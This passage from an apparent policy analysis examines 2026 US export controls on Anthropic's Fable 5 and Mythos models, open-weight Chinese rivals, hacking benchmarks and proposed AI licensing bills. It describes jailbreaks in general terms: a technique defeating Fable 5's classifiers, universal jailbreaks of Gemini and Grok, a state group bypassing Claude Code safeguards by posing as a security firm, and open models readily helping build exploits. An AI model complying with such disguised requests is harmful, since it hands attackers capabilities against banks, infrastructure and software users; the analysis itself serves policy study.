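However, the argument does not apply equally to all the Anthropic users affected by the June order. American citizens and permanent residents lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so the government could say that it never restricted them. The letter did restrict foreigners living in the United States, who generally have First Amendment rights. Foreigners abroad have none, according to a 2020 Supreme Court decision, but Anthropic could use Fletcher's reasoning to assert its own right to address them. Because the court has withdrawn her opinion, that reasoning is now only persuasive authority, not binding precedent.

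What the user asks the model to do also matters. FIRE, a free-speech group, distinguishes AI that informs from AI that acts, and notes that a single system can do both. Explaining how an attack works is similar to publishing a textbook, but breaking into a server is conduct, and the First Amendment doesn't excuse it just because the instructions were in words. If a court applied the O'Brien test, the June letter would probably fail the last part, because the letter covered every use of the models, from writing essays to writing exploits, in order to prevent a few.

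### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that fought the encryption controls in the 1990s, condemned the June order on free-speech grounds. It argues that activists and ordinary users need tools like Fable 5 in order to speak, and that restricting access raises the same constitutional concerns as restricting encryption did. It considers export controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse", especially when officials impose them unilaterally and without clear standards. It also complains of unequal treatment, because other models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary testing. The group accepts that the real cybersecurity risks of AI may justify limited rules. (Its statement calls the measure an executive order, although it was a letter from the commerce secretary.)

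The encryption comparison is the weaker part of this argument. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code, whereas Anthropic keeps its code and weights secret and sells a service. If the government stopped a developer from releasing open weights, the 1990s cases would help that developer much more than they help Anthropic.

The stronger part concerns discretion and motive. EFF sees the order as a continuation of the Pentagon's retaliation against Anthropic for refusing its contract terms. If a judge found that officials issued the letter to punish the company for its public stance, the letter would violate the First Amendment whether or not weights or outputs are speech. The evidence of such a motive is much weaker for the June order than for the Pentagon's blacklisting. Press accounts of the Legion LegalTech suit mention only arguments about the limits of the government's statutory powers,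 so the court may not address any of these points in that case.

### What export control can do after publication

BIS can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Existing rules and proposals suggest four candidates.

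BIS could require a license before certain weights are published by amending the exclusion for published information, as it did for gun files. Only a control applied before release could keep the weights from spreading at all, but it would also face the strongest First Amendment objection. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* opposes a different control, which would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, because it would destroy open access and thieves and middlemen would get around it. The article instead favors assessing each model's risks and limiting only the most dangerous models to vetted researchers.

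Under 4E091, a company that took an open model, trained it much further and kept the new weights secret could have needed a license to export them. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, this applied only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. The entry also exempted closed models that used less training computation than the best open model, so each stronger open release would have narrowed the control.

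Anyone may copy published weights, but serving a large model to many customers takes a lot of chips. The November 2026 rule's threshold for data centers that serve Chinese companies equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Such a limit can hold back a commercial service or the training of a new model, but it won't stop a hacking group from running one copy.

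The license requirement for services that assist weapons work would still apply to an American company that knowingly helped a customer adapt a published model to design a biological weapon, even though the weights need no license.

### Chinese open models

Export controls usually restrict what leaves the country, but here the government worries that Americans will use foreign open-weight models. A published Chinese model is outside the EAR, and downloading it is an import, so officials have looked at other powers.

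*Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*, a Hindustan Times summary of Axios's reporting, says the Commerce Department circulated draft rules in summer 2025 that would have used its supply-chain security powers against Chinese open models. Officials also discussed an executive order that would make American hosts guarantee the models' security and accept legal liability. Advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked the draft rules.

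The idea came back after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Stout's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that even skeptics rated it close to the leading American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, and Bessent floated sanctions the same day. According to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers.

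The Entity List, a US trade blacklist, restricts what people send to a listed company. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American chips and software, but an American startup could still download Kimi K3. The Hindustan Times, by contrast, says that American companies would likely need a license to use a listed lab's technology. Sanctions could reach further because they can prohibit Americans from dealing with a company at all, though they might conflict with the Berman Amendment's protection for informational materials.

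The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both have a role, and Anthropic declined to comment. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organized against restrictions, and Nvidia's alliance for open security tools grew to more than 230 members. In an August letter, Microsoft (2026) argued publicly that open weights give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. Both sides have an obvious commercial interest, since closed developers lose customers to free models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run them. The administration shelved the harsher measures and turned to making American open models more competitive.

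In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the industry's campaign went too far, because the government's voluntary testing apparently excludes open models. He would ban any model, open or closed, that failed a safety assessment. He argues that a ban could be enforced because most people get weights from platforms like Hugging Face or run them on American clouds, which US law can reach. He is probably right about ordinary companies, but determined attackers could use copies hosted abroad, and he concedes that reaching those would take cooperation with China.

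A ban on downloading would also raise a question about the right to receive information from abroad. The government's best precedent is the Supreme Court's 2025 decision upholding the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or close it in the United States. But the justices relied on the data that TikTok collected about Americans, and a downloaded model running on a company's own computers need not send any data to China.

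Congress has moved toward narrower measures. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced by two House members on October 1, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defense bill would similarly restrict the Defense Department, including its use of models derived from Chinese ones by further training or distillation. Neither measure had become law by mid-October, when Zhou (2026) reviewed them in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, and no Chinese lab had been added to the Entity List over distillation.

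In November Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries the story, gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear whether the idea had much support in the administration. Two Republican committee chairmen had already written to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor about their use of Chinese models. A federal website had also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

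A disclosure rule would be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a ban. In March 2026 a federal judge in California found that a state law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data probably does not violate the amendment. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), the judge treated the summaries as commercial information that helps customers choose between models. A notice that a company uses Qwen would help customers in much the same way, but if officials wanted it mainly to shame companies, challengers would have an argument that the California law's wording did not give them.

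## What a control on a model achieves and what it costs

Export controls do little about a model that anyone can download, so the case for them depends on what they achieve in the months when only the developer has the weights. A hostile intelligence service that can't use a model like Mythos 5 has to wait until another developer matches it. Meanwhile, the people who maintain software for banks and power companies can use the model to find and patch flaws. Closing foreign accounts also stops laboratories from collecting the answers they would need to copy the model. A letter from BIS binds a company as soon as it arrives, so officials who learn that a safeguard has failed can restrict the model before they draft a rule.

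Opponents of the June order concede parts of this. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue against controlling models but accept that a Mythos-class model whose guardrails failed could help a hostile actor attack fragile financial and infrastructure systems. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote in Transformer that an export control can provide "friction and time", which he considered worth something but not the same as safety.

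Extra time is more valuable if the danger is close. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that on June 22, ten days into the order, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI models were months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats.

### What attackers could use instead

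A control delays only those attackers who can't get the same help elsewhere. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 8, 2026), by the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, compares several models on two hacking tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and measures how far it gets toward taking over the machine. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

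| Model | Who could use it in late June 2026 | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organizations | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | The public | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The public | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, as a download | 21.4% | 39.3% |

CAISI tested the American models with their classifiers switched off, so GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 would perform worse for the public than these scores suggest. The table has no scores for Mythos 5, which was presumably at least as capable as its predecessor.

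The results don't fully support either side of the June dispute. GPT-5.5, which the order didn't cover, solved more of the puzzles than Mythos Preview. Krikorian adds that GPT-5.5 completed the attack on the UK institute's small simulated company network in two of ten tries, compared with three for Mythos Preview. An attacker who lost Fable 5 on June 12 could have switched to GPT-5.5 the same evening. But Mythos Preview was well ahead at turning a known flaw into a working attack, which is much closer to what worried officials.

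The Chinese open models were further behind. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and admirers in Silicon Valley compared it with Opus 4.8 for carrying out long tasks on its own, but CAISI found its hacking ability closer to that of Opus 4.6, from February. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better in July, according to *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British AISI and the American CAISI. It finished the simulated network attack once in ten tries. On ExploitBench, though, it did not run code of its own choosing on the target in any of the 41 cases, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

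Anthropic and its defenders said that Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model, could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. Those tasks were fairly simple. The claim probably doesn't extend to the harder work that Mythos can do, since even the later Kimi K3 couldn't produce a complete exploit for Chrome.

The open model GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop an exploit in CAISI's tests, and the safeguards on Kimi K3, another open model, didn't stop it from helping either. A criminal might reasonably choose a weaker model that complies over Fable 5, whose classifiers block the most useful requests and whose maker records the traffic.

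Michael Cody, writing in Foreign Policy in Focus, calls the decision not to restrict GPT-5.5 the biggest unaddressed hypocrisy in the government's position. It was at least a serious weakness, because a license requirement on one company's model denies attackers only what that model can do beyond the next best one they can get. In June, the controlled model had a real advantage in writing exploits but only a small one in much else.

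### How long the lead lasts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

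The estimate depends heavily on the test. AISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, five months behind on short hacking tasks and more than seven on long attacks through a network. CAISI put the same model about eight months behind across several subjects, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI also thought the gap was widening, while an independent index showed it holding fairly steady.

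Later figures are in the same range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of that length for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Closed models have a shorter lead in general ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that on December 3 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka compared open models only with closed ones that the public can use, so the lead of a restricted model such as Mythos would be longer.

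In one test, an open model performed nearly as well as a restricted one. The testing company Vals had models attack simulated corporate networks by following multi-step instructions. According to The Geek, a Russian technology site, a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, and OpenAI's Daybreak model, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81%. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

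This lead exists because the leading American developers keep their best weights secret. Export controls on models did not create it, and it would have existed without Lutnick's letter. A control on access makes an adversary wait longer only if the adversary would otherwise have got what it wanted through an account. The June order denied it such an account for 18 days.

### Whether defenders gained time

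By Krikorian's figures, defenders vary in how much they fix with a head start. In a single release, the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. But by late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, and the projects had patched only 97, about 6%. Most of the flaws did not come with a working exploit, and some reports were recent. Still, the projects evidently had too few people to check reports and write patches.

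Slow patching is a good argument for delay. If a project leaves a flaw open from May until October, attackers may find it with an open model released in September. But delay helps only if defenders keep the model while attackers lose it, and the first letter took Mythos 5 away from both. Glasswing partners who still had Mythos Preview could keep using it, because the order didn't cover it. The second letter came much closer to separating the two groups, but it approved only American companies and agencies. Volunteers and firms all over the world maintain software that Americans depend on, and the government did nothing to give them a head start.

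On June 14 a group of security professionals sent a letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized it. The letter had 42 signatures when iTnews covered it in *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. SC Media later counted 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of corporate security.

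In the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, Stamos and colleagues (2026) agreed that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding flaws and weaponizing exploits, but denied that they are uniquely good at it. They argued that any model that writes secure code must be able to check whether code is insecure. They estimated that Chinese open models were only months behind the best American ones, and thought the Chinese government probably had more capable private models. They wrote that taking the best tools from defenders in that situation was dangerous, and Stamos called it "absolutely foolish" in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

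The signatories disagreed on whether the government should regulate AI. If it did, they wanted scientific evaluations with input from industry and academia, democratic rulemaking, transparent enforcement with time to fix problems, and no more restriction than public safety requires.

Two security critics found the letter inconsistent. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, objected that some signatories were playing down offensive abilities they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman, a founder of the security startup Embroidery, said the letter's statements contradicted each other and that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway, because Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing.

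Korman has a point about what most defenders lost, which was Fable 5, a model with protections so strict that the letter's signatories said people in the field joked about them. Opus 4.8, which answers the security questions that Fable 5 refuses, stayed available throughout. The letter is right that the order did defenders no good, but it overstates the harm to people outside Glasswing.

No public reply from Lutnick or Cairncross has surfaced. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that an unnamed official told Axios that the administration regarded one signatory, Katie Moussouris, as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of her to review Amazon's research had raised tensions. The official's remarks do not address any of her technical points.

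### Distillation

The White House science adviser alleged that Moonshot distilled Fable to build Kimi K3. Fable 5 was on sale from June 9 to June 12 and again from July 1, and Kimi K3 came out on July 16. If the allegation is true and Moonshot used Fable 5, it had about 18 days to collect the model's answers. The order had roughly halved the time available, which counts in the government's favor. But Moonshot could still have collected answers from Anthropic's other models throughout, because the order left them on sale.

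Kimi K3's uneven abilities may also be a sign of distillation, a possibility The Decoder raised. The model reached the top of Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, yet did poorly at building exploits. A model trained on Fable 5's answers would see plenty of good code but few exploits, because the classifiers would have blocked most of them. But a laboratory that trained its own model on ordinary programming and ignored hacking would get much the same result.

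A license requirement based on nationality is a poor way to prevent copying, because laboratories that distill models at scale use fake accounts. Developers can detect patterns of bulk collection whatever identity the account holder claims. OpenAI says in its safety report, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that it strengthened its protections against unauthorized distillation for GPT-6.2 in November.

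### Sorting users by nationality

An AI company knows little about most of its users. It usually has an email address, perhaps a payment card, and an internet address that shows roughly where the user is, but none of these proves citizenship. A French engineer on a work visa in Ohio looks the same to the company as an American living nearby, and an American on holiday in Paris looks foreign. Users of business accounts are even harder to identify, because one account may carry requests from thousands of people.

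To comply with the June letter without shutting down, Anthropic would have had to check each user's passport, naturalization certificate or green card and turn away everyone who had none. Many American citizens don't have a passport to hand. The company would also have had to store and protect the identity documents of hundreds of millions of people, which would be a target for hackers.

Developers have built a more modest control, identity checks for the most dangerous functions. OpenAI started a program called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and added levels of verification in April, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Individuals verify their identity on a web page, and companies apply through their OpenAI representative. The highest level gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for security work, at first only to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers.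 Anthropic has its own cyber verification program. By the autumn, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all put their most cyber-capable configurations behind separate access levels, according to Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

These programs are feasible because they cover a small group of people who have a professional reason to apply and often an employer who can vouch for them. They also establish who the applicant is and what the access is for, which is more useful to know than citizenship. They would not satisfy a letter like the one in June, however, unless they also established citizenship, which an ordinary driver's license doesn't prove.

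A determined intelligence service can get past either kind of check. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it confidently linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 companies and government bodies. The group got past the safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm doing authorized tests. Cody concludes that no export restriction could have anticipated or prevented this. That goes a little too far, because checking whether the firm existed might have exposed the group. But a rule that relies on what users say about themselves would not have done so.

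The letter's effect on employees was easier to work out, because Anthropic knew their immigration status. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of the labs' engineers. The figure overstates the effect, because it includes naturalized citizens and green-card holders, whom the EAR don't treat as foreign persons. Still, an engineer on a work visa could not lawfully have used Fable 5 to test the new classifier the government wanted. If the order affected the repair at all, it slowed it until the second letter let foreign staff use at least Mythos 5 again.

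### Allies and customers

Foreign competitors used the order in their advertising almost immediately. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe Z.ai marketing GLM-5.2 as a model that any company could run on its own hardware, regardless of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese lab Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." Even Palantir, an American defense contractor, urged customers around the world to use open-weight models to control their own fate.

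The two scholars say that none of this was a coincidence. They are plainly right about Sakana's sales pitch and plausibly right about the others'. But nobody trains a model in a few days, so these products would have existed without the order.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite the growing market share of Chinese open models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, these went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise probably came before June, and price explains much of it. AISI estimated that one long run on its test network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think also build on Qwen, but nothing connects those choices to the order.

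The prediction that foreign customers would abandon American models because of the order remains unconfirmed, since no published figures separate its effect from that of cheap competition. Some damage is still likely. A European hospital that plans to build a service on an American model now knows that it could lose access in an evening, and it can protect itself with a second supplier or a downloaded model. The downloaded model needn't be Chinese, since Amazon released Ergo's weights on December 1, and BIS cannot switch off a copy that a customer already holds.

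Official cooperation with Britain seems to have continued normally. The joint test of Kimi K3 appeared on July 23, about three weeks after the controls ended. In the autumn OpenAI let AISI test its strongest models with the cyber safeguards off. If BIS had placed those models under a letter like the one Anthropic received, AISI, a British government laboratory, would presumably have needed a license for this testing, which is among American officials' best sources of information about the danger.

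### Stronger models since June

In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that it scored 100% on ExploitBench. CAISI's score for Mythos Preview was 57.2%, though the two tests may have used different settings.

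Under OpenAI's own conditions, Astra would at launch help with defensive work such as reviewing code but would not create exploits. OpenAI had said beforehand that testers would get the advanced cyber functions first and that more defenders would get them later through a program called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, citing the Guardian, reports that the public version has tighter limits than the one AISI tested and that users need separate verification for its cybersecurity functions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with the safeguards off, both Astra models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Anthropic has released Fable 5.1 and, in November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

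No export-control letter about any of these models has become public. BIS letters are private, but one that applied worldwide would be hard to keep secret because foreign customers would notice losing service. The government has relied on voluntary testing before release, and the developers have restricted the dangerous functions themselves.

Other companies' safeguards have also failed, but no such letter to them has come to light. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks that bypassed the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Those models may be less dangerous than Fable 5 once jailbroken, but a universal jailbreak is a much worse failure than the narrow one that Anthropic described in June.

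Officials could argue, much as Kessler told Congress, that the June order made these later letters unnecessary because developers now know what BIS can do and come forward early. That is plausible, but it would mean that the order worked mainly as a threat to the industry, not that keeping Fable 5 from foreigners for 18 days made anyone safer.

### Weights, named users and everyone abroad

A license requirement for exporting unpublished weights imposes little burden. Developers of closed models seldom want to send copies abroad except to their own servers, so BIS would have few transfers to review and could attach security conditions to each. The requirement also guards against a permanent harm, because nobody can take a copy back. Cody objects that chips are heavy and come from a few factories, whereas a model is a file that anyone can send in seconds. That is a good objection to relying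 on export law against thieves, who don't apply for licenses. Preventing theft requires security inside the company, which export law can support by punishing insiders or middlemen. The benefit of the requirement also shrinks as a model ages, because free models may match it within months.

Controls on named end users, such as a military intelligence service or a laboratory that distills models, also impose little burden, because they don't affect ordinary customers. They work best where the seller can identify the buyer, as in a contract with a cloud company or a large corporate account. A spy with a false identity will get past them, so developers also need to run their own checks. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* argues for concentrating on the places where people use models, through identity systems and monitoring, and predicts that this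 work will look more like fraud prevention than nuclear nonproliferation. OpenAI and its competitors already do roughly this for the strongest hacking functions.

A license requirement for all foreign access does far more harm and achieves less. It shuts out the hospital in Toronto, the volunteer who maintains software in Berlin and the developer's own engineer, because they follow the rules. The intelligence officer can get around it with a false name, an American competitor's model or a downloaded one. Officials could still defend such an order as a stopgap for a few days if a model had a dangerous ability that attackers couldn't get elsewhere and its safeguards had clearly failed. In June they had a reasonable argument that the model had such an ability, at least for writing exploits, but their argument that its safeguards had clearly failed was disputed.

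## Licensing laws proposed in place of export letters

An export letter leaves Americans free to use a dangerous model. That makes some sense if the worry is foreign spies, but very little if it is criminals. A law written for AI models could cover every user and have officials judge a model before its release instead of three days after.

A licensing law could also require officials to publish the standard a model has to meet, so that developers could check their own models against it and competitors would face the same test. Officials would then need results showing that a model had failed before ruling against it. Companies could challenge the decision in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, unless Congress included an exemption like the one in ECRA.

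### The June 2 executive order

The administration already had a policy on new models when Lutnick sent his first letter. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on June 2. According to PBS, he had refused to sign an earlier version on May 21 and called off an Oval Office event with technology executives, telling reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

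*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an order that deals mostly with cybersecurity. The order directs agencies to use AI for cyber defense, design a voluntary framework for working with frontier developers before release, and prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled attacks. Latham & Watkins (2026) notes that the prosecutions would rest on existing criminal law.

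Under the voluntary framework, a developer gives the government a "covered frontier model" up to 30 days before releasing it more broadly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* places the 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The partners matter because the order is meant to help developers, the government and operators of critical infrastructure find and repair software flaws together (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

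The agencies involved include the Treasury, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Steptoe adds the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. They had 60 days, until August 1, to build the framework. On August 4 the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) complained that basic questions remained about how the order would work. The U.S. Senate letter that Warner had signed asked the administration which officials evaluate a model's risk and whether independent experts could take part. OpenAI's Astra had gone through the framework by September.

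The order expressly bars reading its section on the framework as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required a license for two of them. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this a stark contradiction and argues that the administration's steps since April amount to a licensing regime in practice. The clause and the license requirement are legally compatible, because the clause limits only what agencies may do under that section, and Lutnick relied on ECRA. The clause therefore gave developers deciding whether to volunteer a model less protection than it seemed to.

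Anthropic, the first company to face a license requirement, says it worked with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies while they developed the order's voluntary alternative to licensing.

### The September accord

In September Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord leaves room for later regulation but relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

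The White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). These auditors can give the government information it would otherwise get from a developer's rival, as it did in a phone call in June. But the accord does not let the auditors or the government stop a release. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company backing out of its promises would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's Greek-language report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

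### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have made three main proposals for binding rules. Hashim and colleagues point out that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
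| Trigger | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations, in the July version | Release of an advanced model | Use inside the company, or release |
| Who tests | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Power to block | Suspension for "imminent catastrophic risk", in the July version | No release without approval | Commerce secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt |
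| Status in early December 2026 | July version in a House committee, revision under way | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft |

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill's threshold counts both the original training run and any later substantial modification, and developers that spend more on AI would face heavier duties. An under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the organizations that assess developers. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that defied the order could face civil or criminal penalties.

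In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The sponsors then disagreed over a rewrite. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan's new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan published a summary on November 19, but a week later there was still no bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The revision contains no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not signed on to it.

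Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It is a licensing law because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see it as writing the administration's current practice into law.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, and is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises companies due process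 and reserves the emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The Commerce Secretary would get that power almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

This Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need dozens of Republicans in the House and at least eleven in the Senate.

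### The same bills in June 2026

Suppose one of these laws had been fully in force on June 9 and had covered Fable 5.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic could have launched the model as it did, once an outside organization had assessed the company's safety practices. When Amazon called, Lutnick would have needed to find an imminent catastrophic risk before he could act. A report of known flaws that weaker models could also find would have been poor evidence of one. Unless the NSA had stronger evidence, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online while Anthropic trained its new classifier. Officials who thought the barrier to Mythos-level abilities had failed would call that a defect in the bill. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill and promotes independent verification, partly agrees. It wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before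 a catastrophe is imminent.

Under the MONITOR Act, the argument would have begun before the launch. The regulator might well have approved Fable 5, because CAISI's researchers reportedly thought its safeguards extraordinarily strong. After Amazon's finding, the dispute would have been over whether a regulator may withdraw an approval, and on what evidence. A licensing law that covers only a model's first release would have left June's dispute largely unresolved.

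Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators at Anthropic would have tested the model and its safeguards for weeks. They might still have missed Amazon's technique, as thousands of hours of testing did. But they would have had access to the model on June 12 and could have tried the technique that afternoon, which would have served both sides better than a phone call about evidence that Anthropic says it never saw in writing. However, if Congress had passed the bill in January 2026, Lutnick would have had the emergency power by June, while the testing regime would not have started until mid-2027.

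A suspension under any of the three would presumably have applied to Americans too, so Anthropic would not have had to sort its users or engineers by nationality, and the hospital in Toronto would have been treated the same as one in Boston. But unless Congress also narrowed BIS's powers, a commerce secretary who couldn't meet the new standard could still send a letter under the old one.

Two narrower bills would have produced different results. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Lieu's office presented it partly as a remedy for what happened in June, when the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". But the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and Amazon's researchers were testing, so it might not have applied to the case his office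 cited.

The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would have the NSA review models for up to 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment, but could deploy the model if the government missed its deadline. Had the bill been law in June, the NSA could have recommended changes to Fable 5 before it went on sale, when they would have cost Anthropic much less.

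### Scoring a jailbreak

To work well after a model is released, each of these laws would need an agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. One candidate is the scale that Anthropic and its partners began drafting in June. It rates a jailbreak by what an attacker gets from it (capability gain and breadth) and how soon it could do harm (ease of weaponization and discoverability).

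In a hypothetical case, a researcher finds that a long sequence of prompts gets a model to write working exploits for one make of controller used in water-treatment plants. Capability gain is high because no weaker model can write them. Breadth is low because the technique fails on everything else. Ease of weaponization is low because the technique takes an expert two days, and discoverability is low because only the researcher knows about it.

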